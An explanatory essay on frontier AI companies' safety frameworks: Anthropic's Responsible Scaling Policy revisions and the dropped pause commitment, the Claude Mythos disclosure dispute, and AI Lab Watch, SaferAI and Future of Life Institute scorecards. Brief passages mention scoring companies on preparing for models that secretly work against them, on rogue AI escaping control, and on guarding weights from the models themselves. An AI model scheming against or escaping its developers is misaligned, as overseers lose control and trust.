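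Lovely updated the article but kept its main point. The original promise covered both warning-sign evaluations and thresholds, but the current policy had only the thresholds. It also lacked the ASL-4 safeguards, which GovAI later observed that Anthropic "never clearly defined."

Whether Anthropic broke its 2023 promise depends on which version of its policy counts. Anthropic removed the promise with little publicity in October 2024, when a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post noticed that it seemed to be gone. Anthropic did not flag the change in its main version history, though a marked-up PDF linked from that page did show it. Anthropic also had a technical defence, because it had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without deciding that the model had definitely passed the threshold. Lovely was wrong to suggest that ASL-4 had no definition at all, but Anthropic had delivered only part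 of what it promised in 2023.

Stein-Perlman did not press this charge.

### Version 3 and the end of the commitment to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and wrote that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

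| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment | Every three months, and after each fourfold rise in effective compute | When a "routine" check finds that six months or a fourfold rise has passed | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Rules above ASL-3 | Promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | ASL-4 safeguards not yet set | No higher ASLs; a "strong argument" for safety, as a recommendation to the industry |
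| Safeguards not ready | Pause | Pause | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Exception | "Extreme emergency" | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | None needed |

An appendix to the policy contains a conditional promise close to one Stein-Perlman suggested in 2024. If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model can show it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match their safety or delay its own work until it can. It will also delay if it is clearly in the lead. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Stein-Perlman had wanted Anthropic to explain what would count as strong evidence, but the policy does not.

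The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. However, the board and the Trust must now both approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks its rivals already pose.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the original idea and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argued that the old commitments worked when they were ambitious but achievable. ASL-3 had led many departments to cooperate on making models harder to jailbreak, which he doubted would otherwise have happened. People at the company understood the higher levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought they might need this protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in time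 without something like a long pause.

Karnofsky also thought the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would greatly damage the company, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that no model had. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure.

Karnofsky also did not expect a pause to persuade anyone. Nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, it still could not show convincingly whether the biological risk was high or low. He expected the company to remain in this "grey zone" for a long time, and he thought a company that stopped work there would seem to be raising a false alarm.

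One critic in the comments argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate danger, that is a reason to doubt it can govern itself, and that Anthropic had responded by removing the consequence. Karnofsky answered that he meant the ordinary psychological pressure that makes people reluctant to admit mistakes, and that this did not imply a failure of governance. His argument gives Anthropic's staff a better reason to be candid in their reports, but no new reason to pause if they report danger.

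Other critics cared more about what Anthropic had led people to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He quoted Hubinger telling an earlier critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger replied that he had been describing what was in the policy and had not claimed that it would never change. Karnofsky accepted that people had easily got the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

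Mowshowitz collected more of these reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Drake Thomas of Anthropic supported the new version but said the early ones "had huge decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through". He also said that employees, including himself, had presented them as more ironclad than they were. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but still wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic should now say it is "intending" to do things, not "committed" to them.

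GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the update at first but warmed to it. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the 2024 footnote had already made the commitment conditional. They preferred honesty about this to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which explain why Anthropic thinks it is justified in going ahead and can cover models it uses only internally.

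Their remaining worry was that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Version 3 requires a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic will also hire someone about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Karnofsky said that an outside review of the first report was under way, and that Anthropic was reluctant to promise more because the practice was new and there were few suitable reviewers. Hatfield-Dodds had given much the same reason sixteen months earlier.

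Karnofsky also rejected the aim of the LeCun test, which is to write rules that would keep even an indifferent company safe, because he thought nobody knew enough to write them. He conceded that nothing in version 3 forces a company to write a good Risk Report, and hoped that outsiders would compare the reports. In 2024, Stein-Perlman had come to accept abstract commitments on the understanding that strong ones need outside auditors. Version 3 is even more abstract and postpones most of the auditing.

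### What counts as "public deployment"?

The new policy led to a dispute over wording within weeks. When Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model much more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the risks. It published one for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, when it announced the model. It said that more than 40 organisations had access in addition to its launch partners, which included Apple, Google and Microsoft. But some of the launch partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks.

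*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* (2026), a LessWrong post, argued that the discussion was probably late. Anthropic seemed to treat the limited release of 7 April as a public deployment, and the post found no principled reason to treat the earlier limited release differently. A commenter replied that "public" naturally means that ordinary members of the public can use the model, and they still could not. On that reading, Anthropic had published before it had to. Another commenter, impatient with such defences, said that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it did not want people to hold it to them.

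Both readings are reasonable because Anthropic had not defined the term. The author proposed counting any release outside the company, and one sentence saying so would resolve the ambiguity.

A second deadline had a flaw similar to the one in "routinely". The policy required Anthropic to publish a similar discussion within 30 days of "determining" that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic started using Mythos internally on 24 February. If it had made that determination the same day, the discussion would have been due around 25 March. But the policy set no date for making the determination, so Anthropic could decide when the 30 days began. It was also unclear whether the requirement applied to Mythos, since Anthropic rated one of the model's risks "very low, but higher than for previous models".

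Version 3.1, published on 2 April, changed the comparison from public models to any models covered in an earlier Risk Report, but kept the word "significant". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discusses two internal models, one of which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and meant only for the company's own use.

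## How did AI Lab Watch score the companies, and how sound were the scores?

Stein-Perlman's posts about the frameworks mostly covered what companies had promised. With the AI Lab Watch scorecard, he tried to grade what the companies were doing, although the first version also gave credit for promises.

Stein-Perlman listed actions that an AI company could take to reduce extreme risks, and used public information to grade how far each company had taken each one. He then sorted the actions into categories, calculated a weighted average for each category, and combined the categories into an overall percentage. AI Lab Watch explained that the weights reflected both how important something was for safety and how much the evidence revealed about it. An important subject could therefore get a low weight because outsiders could see very little of it.

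Stein-Perlman (2024) reported in *Questions for labs* that he had sent several companies questions a week earlier, seeking more than public information. Almost nobody answered, though one person replied in a personal capacity.

The 2024 scorecard covered risk assessment, training, deployment, security, internal governance and alignment research, among other things, and ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest. In May 2025 he replaced it with a new one and, as Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, redid the content from scratch. These were the top three companies' scores in July 2025:

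| Category | What a company should do | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test models for dangerous abilities | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that secretly work against it | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | Publish research and help outside researchers | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | Prepare to stop customers causing a catastrophe | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
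| Preparation for extreme security | Prepare to protect weights and code from the most capable attackers | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | Report incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | Plan for dangerous abilities arriving soon | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

Anthropic's total is the sum of its category scores, each multiplied by the category's weight. Risk assessment contributes 44 × 0.27, or about 11.9 points, and safety research contributes 68 × 0.14, or about 9.5. The other five categories together add only 6.1 points, for a total of 27.5, which the site shows as 27%. Meta scored 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3%, and DeepSeek 1%.

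Stein-Perlman described the weights and many of the scores as largely judgment calls. Weighting all seven categories equally would leave the companies in the same order, with Anthropic at about 26%, Google DeepMind at 20% and OpenAI at 15%.

Google DeepMind did beat Anthropic on scheming, extreme security and planning, which together carry 39% of the weight. For Google DeepMind to tie Anthropic overall, those categories would need to carry about 73%, assuming the other proportions stay the same. Someone who thinks that only preparation for much more powerful models matters could reasonably choose weights like that. But the gaps on scheming and extreme security are only 5 and 2 points, and the scores in those categories are so low that a slightly different reading of the evidence could erase the gaps.

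Changing the weights also doesn't test the grades themselves, and most of the objections were about those.

### What critics said about the scoring

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, criticised the 2024 version in detail. He objected that it gave companies many points for voluntary promises, which they could easily break. Yet he was also surprised that Microsoft got only 1% for risk assessment after signing voluntary commitments at the White House to check for such risks.

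A few days later, Hendrycks complained that the scorecard did not reflect OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Stein-Perlman (2024) replied under *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that OpenAI had pledged only 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. That might be very little by 2027, since computing power was growing so fast. Hendrycks answered that he had heard employees outside the team complain that the team had too much computing power. Later that month, OpenAI disbanded the team.

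Two well-informed people had disagreed about whether the pledge was huge or possibly tiny, and its wording was consistent with both readings. It is hard to see how a scorecard could have scored it correctly.

Hendrycks also thought the site put too much weight on rogue AI (models that escape human control) and too little on dangers such as biological weapons. In the training category, for instance, a company earned twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems that are hard for people to check) as for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Similar work seemed to earn points in other categories too. The 2025 version kept much of this emphasis, with 21% of the weight on scheming and 12% on misuse. That view of the risks is defensible, but it means the total is not a neutral measure of safety, which matters to a reader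 who worries mainly about misuse.

Hendrycks's complaint about security was harder to answer. He thought that Google protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did because it had far more experience, and he mentioned its use of physical security keys, which other companies did not use reliably. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but could not find objective criteria that would capture it from public information, so he asked for suggestions. Hendrycks was not sure what a good checklist would look like either. The 2025 security category avoids part of this problem by scoring companies on their preparation for the most capable attackers, and even Google DeepMind got only 5%.

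Ryan Greenblatt objected that the deployment criteria required particular safeguards, such as checking customers' identities, even though the models of 2024 posed little risk and might not need them. The criteria also penalised companies for publishing model weights, though he thought publishing was probably good for models of that strength. He would have given credit to a company with a credible plan to introduce the safeguards once its models became dangerous. He suspected that any scorecard of this kind would have the same problem.

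Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw but didn't think fixing it would change any company's score. He suggested letting a company earn the points by showing that it was ready to introduce a safeguard and had set a reasonable threshold for doing so. But a company might then earn the points just by saying it would act, a difficulty that also came up in the discussion. Counting only safeguards already in use penalises companies for skipping precautions they don't need yet, while counting plans makes the grades depend on the same vague promises that Stein-Perlman was criticising elsewhere.

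When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt scorecard, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, the company that had come first, asked why there were so many numbers in that case. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Oliver Habryka, who had worked on the design, said the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose, such as where the companies differed most.

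Habryka's defence works well for the individual cells, where a reader can click to see the reasons, but less well for the totals. Another reader asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered. Presumably a company would get 100% by doing everything on the list, but a score of 37% doesn't mean a company is 37% safe, and it might have skipped the one measure that mattered. The totals are more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether any of them is safe enough.

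### Why Stein-Perlman turned from promises to evidence

In 2025, a reader responding to an article about Anthropic backing away from its commitments suggested that a watchdog keep a "wall of shame" for companies that broke their word. Stein-Perlman replied that he was already tracking such things but had doubts about the idea. He thought it would punish the companies that made definite promises, because only they could clearly break them, and that a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that makes none.

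He worried more that the companies' policies were so weak, vague and opaque that a company could follow its policy and still be unsafe. He therefore thought people overrated tracking compliance, compared with asking whether a company was on course to be safe. The reader suggested a table with different colours for making no promise, making one and keeping one. Stein-Perlman called that progress, but said anyone who built such a table would soon notice that nearly all the promises were too vague, and would look at something else.

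This is a good argument against using compliance as the main measure of safety. Google DeepMind, for example, could hardly have broken its first framework, so its perfect record would have shown very little. It is a weaker argument against checking compliance at all, because some promises are definite. Outsiders could learn something, for instance, from whether Anthropic met its old three-month testing interval.

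The 2025 scorecard fits the argument, since it had no separate category for commitments and planning carried the lowest weight. Stein-Perlman launched a second website alongside it, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about companies' tests for dangerous abilities. According to AI Lab Watch, he knew of almost no other analysis of these tests. He argued that the companies' test reports mostly did not support their claims that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities.

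But by late summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their best models might have such abilities. Safety now depended on stopping customers from misusing the models and criminals or extremists from stealing the weights, so Stein-Perlman examined the evidence for both.

Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had outlined their safeguards against misuse reasonably well and published decent evidence that these were hard to get around, though neither had made a complete case. Both relied mainly on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Google DeepMind also used classifiers, but it did not mention in its report that they blocked dangerous answers or how well they worked. xAI wrote that it had deployed "filters" but did not explain what they were. Its model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent, though he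 acknowledged that xAI might have deliberately kept its safeguards narrow.

There was less evidence on security. Stein-Perlman thought current models needed level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, which should keep out criminal gangs. Google DeepMind claimed only level 2, and he believed the claim. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk without specifying which attackers it could resist, and he guessed its security was slightly above level 2. xAI claimed to be secure against motivated non-state attackers, which he found very implausible.

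Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals and corporate spies, which would have been adequate if true. But its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic had added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, and Stein-Perlman presumed it did so because it could not meet the old one. He thought the exclusion probably covered many employees, and an outside hacker who broke into one of their accounts could get the same access.

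The security example shows why a framework's wording is a poor guide by itself. Anthropic had described its aims most fully and Google DeepMind had promised much less, but Stein-Perlman found Google DeepMind's claim the easiest to believe. His verdicts are also limited, because he was judging public statements and had not inspected any company's security.

He considered both problems easy compared with protecting future models from state hackers and from the models themselves. Only Anthropic said it wanted to keep out state hackers, and Stein-Perlman did not think it was on track to do so by the time AI dramatically sped up AI research. If such protection was too burdensome for one company, he wanted that company at least to have much better security than its rivals and to prepare to prove it.

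Stein-Perlman last updated AI Safety Claims Analysis on 1 September 2025 and AI Lab Watch on 15 September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The scores therefore don't reflect Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause or OpenAI's handling of Astra.

### How others graded the companies

Two later projects filled some of the gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, graded the wording of twelve companies' frameworks. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will".

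Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The one-point gap at the top means little, since Stelling and colleagues' figures for governance differ by up to four points between their table and their discussion. They concluded that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response was adequate, or tell whether it had kept its word. They added that California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

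They also compared successive versions of the same framework, which is not possible with a single set of scores. In February 2025, xAI committed to let outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give qualified outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI progress, but in version 3 it replaced that figure with "substantially accelerating".

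They also combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion into one imaginary framework, which helps separate avoidable vagueness from the kind nobody knows how to fix. This imaginary framework scored 51%, nearly three times the median. On governance, including who makes decisions and who audits them, it scored 75% against a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying clauses that others had already written. It scored only 28% on analysing risk and setting thresholds, where the companies had few good examples to copy and suitable methods may not exist yet.

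These scores rate what the companies wrote, not what they do. Meta got 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch had put Google DeepMind far ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta wrote more explicitly about how its models might cause harm, while Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch gave credit for things outside the frameworks, such as safety research. A company can also write a good clause and then ignore it. xAI had promised to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results.

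The Future of Life Institute's index is broader than AI Lab Watch. When AI Lab Watch launched, Stein-Perlman said that a version designed to attract attention would need a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts to do the scoring, and less focus on existential risk. He expected someone else to build it soon. The institute's index, whose fourth edition appeared in July 2026, is close to what he described. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including some that were not categories in the 2025 AI Lab Watch scorecard, such as current harms and whistleblower protection. Five of the companies also answered a survey, a better response than Stein-Perlman got in 2024.

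| Company | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026: overall | Future of Life Institute, July 2026: framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 17% | 33% | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 5% | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 3% | 16% | F | D |

Anthropic leads in every column, but the scores aren't independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, though its own panel did the scoring. It also used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. Axios pointed out that several panel members share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, which got an F, objected that the approach penalised companies that publish their model weights, much as Hendrycks had objected to AI Lab Watch two years earlier.

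The index was more up to date than the other two gradings, and its reviewers had seen what happened to the commitments to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also criticised the companies for making their precautions depend on what competitors do. Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework, partly because the reviewers found its definitions and thresholds the most detailed.
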